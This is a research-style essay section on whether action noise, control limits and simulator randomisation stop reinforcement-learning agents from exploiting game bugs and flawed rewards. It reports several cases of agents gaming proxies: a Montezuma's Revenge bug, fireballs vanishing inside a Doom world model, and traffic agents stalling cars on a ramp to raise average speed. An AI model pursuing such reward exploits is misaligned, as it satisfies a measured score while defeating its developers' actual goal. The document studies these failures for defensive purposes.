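Different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent on a game in which the player explores chambers, collects keys and avoids traps. Random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps.

The agent learned from one demonstration worth 71,500 points, recorded with a tool that allowed rewinding the game to correct mistakes. It first practised from a point near the end of the demonstration. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts matched the demonstration's score, the starting point moved earlier, until the agent was playing the whole game. The trained agent scored 74,500 when the only randomness came from small variations in its own choices.

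The same policy did very differently under other conditions:

- With up to 30 idle actions at the start, most episodes still reached at least 71,500 points.
- With a stickiness of 0.25 on every frame, the average fell to 10,000.
- With a 1 percent chance of a random action, held for four of the agent's steps, the average fell to 8,400.

Sticky actions removed 87 percent of this agent's score, though it would have seemed robust if tested only with idle starts. Salimans and Chen trained only one agent because each run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the exact figures may not be typical.

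The agent's route mostly followed the demonstration, and Salimans and Chen do not attribute its score to a bug. The agent lost most of its points under the noise because the game penalises small errors and because it hadn't practised with that much noise. Salimans and Chen say, on anecdotal evidence, that human players also score much lower under such disturbances, though they lose less than the agent did.

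A fall in score under noise is therefore weak evidence that an agent was exploiting something. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw similar fragility in Breakout. Their best network knocked a hole in one side of the wall and sent the ball through it to collect many points at once, a well-known strategy that other learning methods also find. Yet from some of the idle starts, the same network lost quickly with only a few points.

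### What noise costs agents that react

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared DQN with Rainbow, a stronger successor, in *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement learning research. Sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow scored higher than DQN with or without sticky actions. The framework turns them on by default.

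The ranking of agents may sometimes depend on the test conditions. Castro and colleagues ran four agents in Seaquest under the settings that each agent's developers had published, none of which included sticky actions, and C51 was far ahead. Under Dopamine's own settings, which include sticky actions, IQN led from early in training. Those settings also changed when an episode ends and how often the agents explore at random, so sticky actions may not have caused the change in ranking. Castro and colleagues do attribute most of the change in the size of the scores to sticky actions.

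Later agents have mostly coped well with this noise. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) trained and tested its agent with sticky actions, and the agent still outperformed the human baseline. Its mean score fell slightly because part of the agent learns by using what happened on the screen to predict which action it took. When the game repeats the previous action instead, the agent trains on a wrong label. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* suggests that the drop would be much smaller if the noise did not corrupt these labels.

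Hausknecht and Stone anticipated this problem in 2015. Every agent needs a more complicated connection to the game if the emulator reports that it has overridden an action, but agents may lack information they need if it doesn't. A developer who adds noise to a new game has to make the same choice, and telling the agent which action the game executed may avoid some of the harm from the noise.

Sticky actions can do much more harm to agents that receive a curiosity reward, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward helps in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. One such agent, BYOL-Explore, measures unfamiliarity by how badly it predicts what will happen next. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested it in Montezuma's Revenge by counting the rooms it discovered. With sticky actions and only the curiosity reward, the count levelled off immediately.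 Adding the game's points to the reward helped only slightly.

The likely explanation is that an agent cannot learn to predict a random draw. Its prediction error never disappears, so it can keep earning curiosity reward from the noise without going anywhere new. If so, noise added to prevent one kind of exploit would have created another, because the curiosity bonus is part of the agent's proxy reward.

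*Curiosity in Hindsight* also tested BYOL-Hindsight, a variant built to handle randomness. With sticky actions, it explored most of the rooms, and without them it did as well as the original. These results come from only three training runs per condition, but the difference between the two agents was large.

Researchers have also been slow to agree on a common test. *First return, then explore* (2020) noted that many recent papers still used idle starts, even though the community had recommended sticky actions. It tested its agent with both at once so that the test would be at least as hard as those in other papers. Scores from this period are comparable only if the papers used the same kind of noise.

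By 2026, researchers were promoting new methods for their ability to handle randomness, which still caused difficulty in the hardest games. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight as among the strongest curiosity-based agents on games that are hard to explore, but add that both remain limited in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, especially when the game includes randomness.

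### What researchers did when they found bugs

A direct test would be to take an agent that already uses a known bug, raise the stickiness in steps, and count how often the bug still works. The closest experiment is the one on Q\*bert by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, in which the bug still worked in eight of 30 episodes with idle starts. But this result is little evidence about sticky actions, which disturb the whole episode. Reports from people who triggered the bug by hand suggest that it would still work with a delay of a frame or two.

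*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a two-phase method. The first phase searches the game by returning to promising states and exploring from them. The second, called robustification, trains a policy to follow the best routes despite noise.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the search found a bug called the "treasure room curse", which lets the player stay in the room at the end of a level and keep collecting gems. The best route used this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level. The researchers filtered out those routes before robustification. This suited their purposes, but robustifying the routes would have shown whether a policy could learn to trigger the bug reliably under noise.

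Mhammedi and Cohan likewise used a visual detector to block a newly found bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Both teams removed a particular bug they had noticed. Noise would be more valuable against bugs nobody has noticed, but these experiments provide no evidence about how well it would work.

Some faults distort scores in ways that input noise can't correct. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports games that got stuck forever even when the agent acted completely at random. It also describes a score counter that rolls over to zero at a million points, giving the agent a reward of minus one million. As a result, an agent that was playing almost perfectly could have received a lower reported score than a weaker one. The same rollover occurred in Video Pinball and Defender.

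Noise may also do little to stop an agent from discovering an exploit if the agent can save the game. Mhammedi and Cohan's method runs multiple copies of the game, 32 in some experiments, and plays each with random actions for three to 20 steps at a time. It then saves the surviving copy with the most points and uses it to replace any copies in which the player has died. A copy stops as soon as it earns a reward, so that nothing can go wrong before the points are saved.

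In a search that can restart from saved states, an exploit that works once in a hundred attempts needs to work only once, because every later attempt can start from the saved success. The search doesn't produce a policy, so a second stage has to train one to play the whole route. Noise could still make an unreliable exploit not worth using, but only if the noise is present during this training and the exploit needs more precision than the rest of the route.

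## What happens when controls are made coarser, slower or delayed?

Developers can also limit an agent's controls by a fixed rule. They can round its actions to a few sizes, make it hold each action for several frames, cap how many actions it takes in a given time, or delay every action by the same amount. Researchers have mostly used these limits to make matches against people fair or to make agents look human, so there is more evidence about how much the limits reduce performance than about which exploits they stop. A fixed limit can make a particular exploit impossible, but an agent that trains under it can learn to work within it, sometimes with little loss of performance.

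### What each limit takes away

Rounding restricts the size of an action. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained agents to play the fighting game and reduced the controller's main stick to nine positions. The agents could also press one of five buttons or none, which gave them 54 possible actions. Rounding of this kind removes any exploit that depends on an exact angle, but it also removes the precise angles and partial tilts that skilled players use routinely.

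Frame skip limits how soon one action can follow another. Melee runs at 60 frames per second, and Firoiu and colleagues let their agents act on every other frame. They would have preferred to skip more frames, to bring the agents closer to human play. However, some characters can make a low jump, called a short hop, only if the player releases the jump button within two frames of pressing it. An agent that held every action for three frames could not do this, so a longer frame skip would have removed an ordinary skill along with any exploit that needs equally fast inputs.

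Frame skip also slows reactions slightly. In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum calculate that holding each action for *f* frames adds an average delay of (f − 1)/2 frames. With a frame skip of four, that is 25 milliseconds.

An action cap limits how many actions an agent takes over a period, but not when it takes them. An agent that acts on every other frame takes 1,800 actions per minute, while Firoiu and colleagues note that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. To reach 400 by frame skip alone, a developer would have to make the agent hold every action for nine frames, which rules out all faster combinations. A cap of 400 would still let the agent press two buttons in quick succession if it did less at other times. A cap therefore works best against sustained superhuman activity, such as steering dozens of units separately through a battle, and does little against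 a trick that needs one perfectly timed press.

A fixed delay stops an agent from reacting instantly, such as by countering an attack on the frame the attack starts, but it also prevents legitimate last-moment blocks and dodges.

These limits do little against an exploit that works with slow, rough inputs, such as repeating one move in a fighting game. A delay or a cap on actions per minute would not affect the agent's choices in a turn-based game such as NetHack, because the game waits for the player.

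### Why agents can learn around a fixed limit

Unlike noise, a fixed limit has the same effect on every attempt. It works like one more rule of the game, and training searches for the highest-scoring behaviour that the rule allows.

In a deterministic game, a fixed delay should do almost nothing to stop the Brute, the memorising algorithm that sticky actions defeated. If a trick needs a button press on frame 1,000 and every action arrives 12 frames late, the agent can press the button on frame 988. It can shift a whole memorised sequence in the same way, unless the trick comes in the first 12 frames of the game.

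Delay hurts an agent much more when it has to react. In 2018 experiments, Firoiu and colleagues queued each action so that the game executed it a fixed number of steps later. They trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to five steps, or 333 milliseconds. Longer delays lowered scores substantially in five of the games, and the results in Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. In Melee, longer delays also hurt agents that trained against the hardest built-in opponent.

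These agents could see which actions were waiting in the queue, so in principle they had all the information they needed. But they had to learn how those actions would change the situation before a newly chosen action took effect. With 54 possible actions, a queue of four can contain about 8.5 million different sequences.

Firoiu and colleagues then added a neural network that predicted the game's next state. The agent ran this network forward through the queued actions to predict the state in which its next action would take effect, and chose that action accordingly. They trained agents with a four-step delay against one another, and those that predicted all four steps beat those that predicted two steps or none by a wide margin.

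They also tested agents against Professor Pro, then the top Melee player in the UK and 41st in the world:

| Delay | Prediction | Training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | None | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 200 milliseconds | Full | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 233 milliseconds | Full | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

There are too few games here to rule out chance, but the improvement fits both the results from the agents' matches against one another and the progress since 2017. In the earlier study, agents that reacted in 33 milliseconds knocked out ten ranked professionals 65 times and lost 36 lives. Firoiu and colleagues found that agents were still fairly strong with delays of two or four frames, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames. A year later, agents with a delay of 12 frames could win games against a professional.

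Melee is hard to predict because the opponent is a person. A single-player game on a deterministic emulator, where agents found many of the exploits described earlier, should be much easier to predict. A fixed delay may therefore hinder ordinary reactive play more than it hinders the use of a reproducible bug. Adding noise would make the delay a better defence, because the agent could no longer predict its exact position and would have to wait out the delay before correcting a mistake. That combination seems untested against a known bug.

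### AlphaStar and the action cap

DeepMind set an early cap on how fast its StarCraft II agent AlphaStar could act, but AlphaStar got around it in a different way. With the cap in place, it won five games in a row against the professional player MaNa in December 2018. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined recordings of the games. In the second game AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270, and in their fastest five seconds AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 and MaNa 615.

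These figures suggest that AlphaStar was the slower player, but it was fastest in battle, where nearly every action was a precise command. It seemed to save much of its allowance of actions for the fights that decided the game. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders.

Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals, who typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat. He could not confidently identify any peak above 450 that consisted of real combat commands. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa.

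The period over which a developer counts actions matters a great deal. A cap of 180 per minute averaged over a ten-minute game would allow 1,800 actions, which the agent could take in bursts of any size. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun, in *We spoke to Google about their AI*, that limits over longer periods also applied. DeepMind (2019) called these limits stronger than before and said it had worked on them with the professional player TLO.

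Even the newer rule allows short, exact sequences. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, so the five-second limit alone would allow all 22 actions within one second.

Vinyals and colleagues wanted to limit AlphaStar because StarCraft's designers built the game for people, whose reactions and actions are limited in speed. Removing those limits would change the nature of the game. AlphaStar also had to view the map through a movable camera, and in live matches its actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after the frame they responded to. The agent chose in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to notice unexpected events.

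No accepted standard exists for such limits. Vinyals and colleagues consulted professional players and staff at Blizzard, the game's developer. They contrast AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, which beat a professional team at the game Dota 2 under simplified rules, with fewer characters and no camera restriction.

AlphaStar still reached a higher rating than 99.8 percent of ranked human players. To measure how the cap affected performance, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different caps in a simplified setting with one map and one faction. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a larger gap between two ratings means the stronger player should win more often, and set the rating of an agent that never acts to zero.

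| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's own | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No actions allowed | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap lowered the rating by only four points, while removing it lowered the rating by 148. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 148 points corresponds to winning about 70 percent of games. Vinyals and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that agents with more actions may have spent their training refining control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. The amount of training was the same for every cap, so an uncapped agent might catch up if it trained for longer.

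The camera restriction more clearly hurt performance. An agent trained only to imitate human games beat one of StarCraft's built-in opponents 96 percent of the time without the restriction and 87 percent with it.

Coarser controls can also make a game easier to learn. Volokh and Halfond, in *Automatic Action Space Specification for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*, analysed the code of seven games to find which inputs each one responds to. Their method reduced mouse positions to a four-by-four grid, and the agents held each action for four frames. These agents clearly outperformed agents that had to choose among all common keyboard and mouse inputs. The method also blocked actions that were invalid at a given moment, so the coarser controls explain at most part of the gain.

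### Coarser control and the true reward

The Melee and StarCraft experiments measured how well agents played, but they had no separate measure of the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured both the true and proxy rewards while varying control precision, though in a traffic simulator rather than a game. An agent controlled the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controlled the rest. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration. The proxy rewards were slightly wrong versions of it, such as one that replaced journey time with average speed.

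In the experiment, the simulator rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of ε. If ε was 0.5, for example, it executed 0.8 as 1.0 and 0.2 as zero. A smaller ε gave the agent finer control, and as ε decreased, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

This supports coarse control as a defence. With finer control, the agents earned about the same proxy reward but drove in ways that were worse for traffic. This suggests that coarse control was not blocking a precise trick for earning more proxy reward. Perhaps finer control allows more driving styles that earn the same proxy reward, and training on the proxy reward does not favour the one with the highest true reward. Pan and colleagues do not describe what the agents did differently, so this explanation is a guess.

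The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave an agent better observations. In a simulation of COVID-19, the agent could tighten, relax or maintain social distancing rules each day. It saw test results but not the true number of infections. Its proxy reward was based on infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also included the political cost. When they raised the rate of random testing, the agent earned a similar proxy reward but a slightly lower true reward.

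Blurring an agent's observations might therefore help in the same way as coarsening its controls. But each result comes from a single simulated environment, and Pan and colleagues plot the two drops without stating their sizes. The study included one game, the Atari title Riverraid, but the researchers varied network size and training length there, not control precision. A developer can't infer from these results how far to coarsen a game's controls, or whether doing so would help.

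### Human-like limits in a Mario game

Another line of research uses limits to make agents look less mechanical. In a project that ran from 2013 to 2015, Katayose (2016), in *Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints*, reports on agents for Infinite Mario Bros., an imitation of a Nintendo platform game. The researchers suspected that people see behaviour as natural when it has adapted to the limits of a body. They therefore imposed four "biological constraints":

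- For sensory error, they added random noise to the positions the agent observed.
- For delay, they gave the agent information that was several hundred milliseconds old.
- For fatigue, they subtracted reward whenever the agent changed keys.
- To balance practice and novelty, they made the agent experiment more in places where it often failed.

Only the delay sets a fixed limit on how quickly the agent can react. The fatigue penalty is more like a soft cap on actions, since the agent can still act quickly if the gain is worth the penalty.

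Twenty people compared short clips for human-likeness. They rated a learning agent with all four constraints above the same agent without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The constraints did make a significant difference for a second agent, which planned its route by searching ahead. The raters also judged the constrained learning agent to be more human than the clips of real people, and this difference was significant for the beginner and the expert.

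The report does not give game scores. In the later *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network*, Morita and Hosobe asked ten people to rate human-likeness and skill from 1 to 7. They applied sensory error, a four-frame delay and fatigue to a simple learner, Q-learning, and to the more capable DQN. They also added "confusion", which increased the error and delay when many objects surrounded Mario.

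| Player | Human-likeness | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no limits | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning, three limits | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Q-learning, with confusion added | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| DQN, no limits | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| DQN, three limits | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| DQN, with confusion added | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Human | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Morita and Hosobe also found that agents without limits dodged at the last moment, while agents with limits jumped early and left a margin. When there were many enemies, the limited agents waited instead of forcing their way through. A developer would want this change from a defence against precision tricks, although neither study counted exploits.

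Looking human is also a poor test of whether play is legitimate. In a follow-up, Katayose showed people clips of another Nintendo game, ranging from basic jumping to a record speedrun. Viewers became less confident that a person was playing as the play became more skilled. A developer who tightened the limits until an agent looked human could remove expert play.

*Game AI with Human-like Behavior Based on the Sarsa(λ) Algorithm* (Kubo, 2026), a student project, builds on the same four constraints with a different learning algorithm. Like the earlier work, it aims to make agents seem less mechanical.

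### Do limits only hide the problem?

Critics can object that a handicap leaves the faulty reward in place, so a stronger agent will eventually find an exploit that works despite the handicap. Several of these results support that objection. Under the same limits, DQN played better than the human while Q-learning played worse, and better prediction recovered some of the performance that Melee agents had lost to delay.

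Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their main experiments, they left the controls unchanged and made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The true reward fell in five of nine tasks, and in four of those five the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. One task rewarded average speed where a ramp joined a highway. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars into the traffic, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

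A car doesn't need fine control to stand still, so rounding its acceleration would not have prevented this exploit. A developer who tested coarse controls on a small network might have concluded that they worked, then seen the exploit appear in a larger one.

The Melee agents found an exploit that would probably also work with a delay. Firoiu and colleagues report that their Q-learning agents consistently learned to trick the built-in opponent into killing itself. The agent stood at the edge of the stage and let the opponent begin a two-hit attack. The first hit landed, which slightly reduced the agent's reward, but the second missed and carried the opponent off the stage. The trick relies on the opponent behaving predictably, so an agent with slow reactions could prepare for it.

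Even a capable agent cannot get around every limit. If it must hold every action for three frames, no amount of training lets it release a button after two. When a developer knows which inputs an exploit needs, and the agent has no other way to trigger it, a fixed limit that blocks those inputs stops the exploit completely.

Limits set at human level offer less protection, because people also use exploits. Players report triggering the Q\*bert bug by hand, and speedrunners perform the *Vice City* credits glitch with human reflexes. An agent limited to human speed and precision could in principle learn to do either.

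## Does it help to randomise the simulated game itself?

Control noise disturbs the agent's inputs but not the game itself. Developers can also train the agent in a copy of the game and make the copy unpredictable, or vary the game's physics between episodes. Both methods can stop an agent from exploiting errors that exist only in the copy. They don't necessarily remove a bug in the real game, because the copy may contain that bug too.

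### Why an agent learns a copy's mistakes

Developers train agents in a copy of the real environment when the original is slow, expensive or easy to damage. The copy may be a programmed simulator or a world model that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next. Both will be wrong in places, and if an error makes some behaviour score higher in the copy than it would in reality, training favours that behaviour. World models are especially vulnerable because they are least accurate in situations that rarely appear in the recordings, and an agent that keeps changing its behaviour is likely to reach them.

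Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. A copy is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the copy but lower in the real environment. This can happen even when the reward is correct in both, because the error is in how the copy responds to the agent's actions.

For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost any error makes a copy exploitable if the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely. The exceptions are errors that leave the ranking of policies unchanged and cases in which every policy scores the same. Restricting the agent to policies that are close to optimal does not help.

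If the simulated game has the same error every time, an agent can build its whole policy around it. Randomising the simulation can make the error unreliable, much as control noise does with a trick that needs precise control, but it also makes ordinary play harder.

### The Doom agent that made fireballs vanish

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested this in *World Models* on a scenario from the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes.

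The experiment had five steps:

1. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes in which the player acted at random.
2. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network to predict the next compressed frame, and whether the player would die, from the current frame, the chosen action and its memory of earlier frames.
4. They used an evolution strategy to train a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside the second network. The controller never saw the real game.
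5. They put the controller into the real game and measured how long it survived.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired in some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the second network's entire internal memory, as if a player could see all the variables inside a game engine. This made it easier to find movements that caused the network to make mistakes.

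Their remedy relied on how the second network predicts what happens next. The network gives probabilities for several alternatives, such as a monster firing or standing still, and then draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how random the draw is. In the standard formula, an alternative with probability *p* gets a weight of p^(1/τ), and the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

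At τ = 1, the draw follows the network's own probabilities. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to 1.2 percent, and at τ = 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to 15.6 percent.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 episodes of the real game. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

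| Temperature (τ) | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not tested | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | not tested | 820 ± 58 |

The controller with the best real score had less than half the highest training score. Someone who chose a controller by its score in the copy would have picked the one trained at τ = 0.10, which had the lowest real score and did no better than random play.

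However, at τ = 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no fireballs to learn to dodge. The poor results at that temperature therefore do not show that the controller had found a way to exploit the simulation. Much of the improvement between τ = 0.50 and τ = 1.00 may come from the monsters firing again.

The change in temperature from 1.00 to 1.15 is better evidence that extra noise helps, because only temperatures above 1 add more randomness than the network learned from the recordings. The score in the real game rose by 26 percent, from 868 to 1,092. Luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the difference. Although the standard deviations are large, each average covers 100 episodes, so it is uncertain by only about 50 steps. Luck in training might still explain the difference, since Ha and Schmidhuber seem to have trained only one controller at each temperature.

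At τ = 1.30 the copy became so difficult that the agent learned less, and its score in the real game fell to 753. The agent also played more cautiously, with much less variation between episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune. Tuning it requires some testing in the real game, because the score in the copy falls steadily as the temperature rises and so doesn't show which value is best.

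### Too little noise and too much

Researchers evolving robot controllers had met the same problem two decades earlier. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They measured how much the real robot's sensors and motors varied, then evolved neural networks in the simulator with no noise, with the measured amount and with twice that amount.

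They did this for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, with five runs per task at each noise level. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot. They scored each network out of ten on its behaviour in simulation and on how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
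| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

One network that evolved without noise learned to turn exactly 90 degrees every time. In simulation, this kept the robot circling the room without hitting anything, which earned a high score. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route. The network also ignored obstacles on one side, and the robot ran into them.

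Doubling the noise led to the opposite kind of exploit, in which a network came to depend on the randomness that was supposed to make it robust. The network steered towards the lamp with two sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive it forward. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot advanced. The real robot had less noise, so it mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

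The marks are subjective, and five runs per condition are few. Jakobi and colleagues also considered whether extra noise could blur a simulator's remaining errors, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive. Their best results came with realistic noise, whereas the Doom agent did best with slightly more randomness than its world model had learned. Perhaps the world model had more errors to blur, but the two experiments are too different to tell.

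### Randomised physics

Noise of this kind changes from moment to moment. Robot researchers also vary the physics itself, for example by making objects heavier or floors more slippery in some episodes than in others. This method, *domain randomisation*, replaces the score in one simulator with an average over many:

choose the policy π that maximises the average of J(π, μ) over random draws of μ

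Here μ is a list of physical settings, and J(π, μ) is the average score of policy π under those settings. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction contributes little to this average.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 settings over wide ranges. Joint damping, for instance, varied from 0.2 to 20 times its default value.

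A simple network trained without randomisation failed in all ten of its trials on the real arm. With randomisation, the same type of network succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28. Peng and colleagues note that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of a simulator, but they do not identify an exploit in this experiment. The network trained without randomisation may have failed only because the real arm moved differently from the simulated one.

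Small variations in timing mattered. During training, the simulator lengthened each 40-millisecond step by a random amount that averaged between one and eight milliseconds. When Peng and colleagues removed this jitter but kept the other randomisation, the success rate of the network with memory fell from 89 to 29 percent. Removing the noise from its observations lowered the rate to 25 percent, while fixing the masses of the arm's parts lowered it only to 64 percent.

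Memory helps because the agent can work out the current physics from how the puck and arm respond. This is useful for a robot, but it could weaken randomisation as a defence against exploits. Suppose an exploit works in a quarter of the variants and earns 20,000 points there, while a failed attempt earns 5,000 and intended play earns 15,000. An agent that can't tell the variants apart would average 8,750 points by always attempting the exploit, which is less than it would earn from intended play. An agent that recognises the variant can use the exploit only where it works and play as intended elsewhere, which averages 16,250. The agent has time to identify the variant when the physics stays fixed for a whole episode, but not when noise changes at every step.

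Randomisation also covers only the errors that the simulator's settings can represent. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulator's physical settings is equivalent to adding certain extra forces at a robot's joints. The agent never practises for real-world differences that no combination of settings can reproduce, such as an unusual form of friction. Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra forces with a small neural network whose weights they randomly redraw for each episode, which allows a wider variety of disturbances.

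*SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every variant of a simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet a policy trained across the variants breaks a safety limit in the real environment. This can happen when all the variants underestimate how much the same action counts towards that limit, because averaging over them does not correct an error they share.

Wider ranges can also reduce performance, because an agent that must cope with more varied physics may choose actions that are safe in every setting but not excellent in any. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this can reduce precision in tasks that need fast, accurate movement. In games, the agent could lose skilled play along with the exploits.

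Researchers disagree about how common domain randomisation still is. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that excessive randomisation makes policies so conservative that robot developers have largely abandoned the method and now measure the real robot more carefully. Cha and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely adopted technique for moving policies from simulation to reality. Both may be partly right, because developers can combine the two approaches. *Physical AI* (2026) describes measuring what one can and randomising only what remains uncertain. It also describes starting with narrow ranges and widening them automatically as the agent improves.

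### What newer world-model agents do

World models have become much larger since the Doom experiment. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play Minecraft by reinforcement learning inside a video world model trained mostly on recordings. Model exploitation remains a central concern for such agents, and recent work mostly addresses it in ways other than raising the temperature.

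A common one is to let the agent imagine only a few steps at a time, so that errors have less chance to build up, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can plan with a guarantee. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the most by which the copy can misjudge the probability of any outcome of a single action, and let ε be the size of disagreement a developer will tolerate. The copy and the real environment cannot then rank two policies in opposite orders, both by more than ε, as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

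H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each further step. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the horizon is 100 steps.

If ε = 1 and the copy can be wrong by one percentage point, H is only 11 steps. To reach 101 steps, the error must be a hundred times smaller. This is a worst-case guarantee, so an agent that plans further ahead will not necessarily find an exploit. The guarantee also doesn't explain why extra noise helped in Doom, since a temperature above 1 probably makes the copy less accurate, which shortens the guaranteed horizon. But the noise only had to make the exploits score worse than dodging during training, not prevent every wrong ranking.

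Another remedy is to make a new plan after every step. The agent *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this and looks only a short distance ahead. When it was tested on swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted scores were close to its actual ones, which suggests that it was not exploiting its model much. The comparison covers only this task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. *Dream-MPC* also suggests using several models at once, since a mistake in one is less likely to appear in all of them.

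Developers can also correct the simulated game as the agent changes. World-VLA-Loop, a method for training robot policies, records what the updated policy does and trains the world model on those recordings. The corrections then cover the situations the agent now visits, where a fixed simulation would be most likely to fail. Ha and Schmidhuber earlier proposed a similar loop for games too complex to explore through random play. *RENEW* (2026) aims to repair exploited errors using preferences.

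### When the bug is in the real game

All these methods assume that the real environment is right and the copy is wrong. Testing the Doom controller in the real game could reveal the vanishing-fireball trick because fireballs do not vanish there. But if the real game contains a bug, a policy that exploits it will score highly on the same test.

A learned copy of the game might lack the bug by accident. The Q\*bert bug appears only after the player completes the first level, so a world model trained on random play would probably contain few or no examples of it. An agent trained entirely inside that model would then be unlikely to learn the bug. But this protection ends if developers keep updating the model with the agent's own play. Once the agent triggers the bug in the real game, the model can learn it like any other part of the game, and will reproduce it better as the model becomes more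 accurate.

If the simulated game does contain the bug, randomising the simulation has the same limits as control noise. No published experiment seems to have tested a randomised simulation against a known bug in the real game.

Varying the physics has a similar limit, because it does not remove faults in code that all the variants share. Making the water thicker in some episodes would have changed how Sims's virtual creatures swam, but the simulator errors they exploited would have remained. The same could be true of the fault that let hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes.

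Randomising the game can help against a reward loophole only if it changes the conditions that make the loophole rewarding. In CoastRunners, varying how the boat handles would have left the lagoon and its targets in place. Varying the course might have helped more, but an agent that can see the course could still race where it has to and circle wherever it finds a lagoon.

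## How can the goal or the rules be changed so that an exploit no longer pays?

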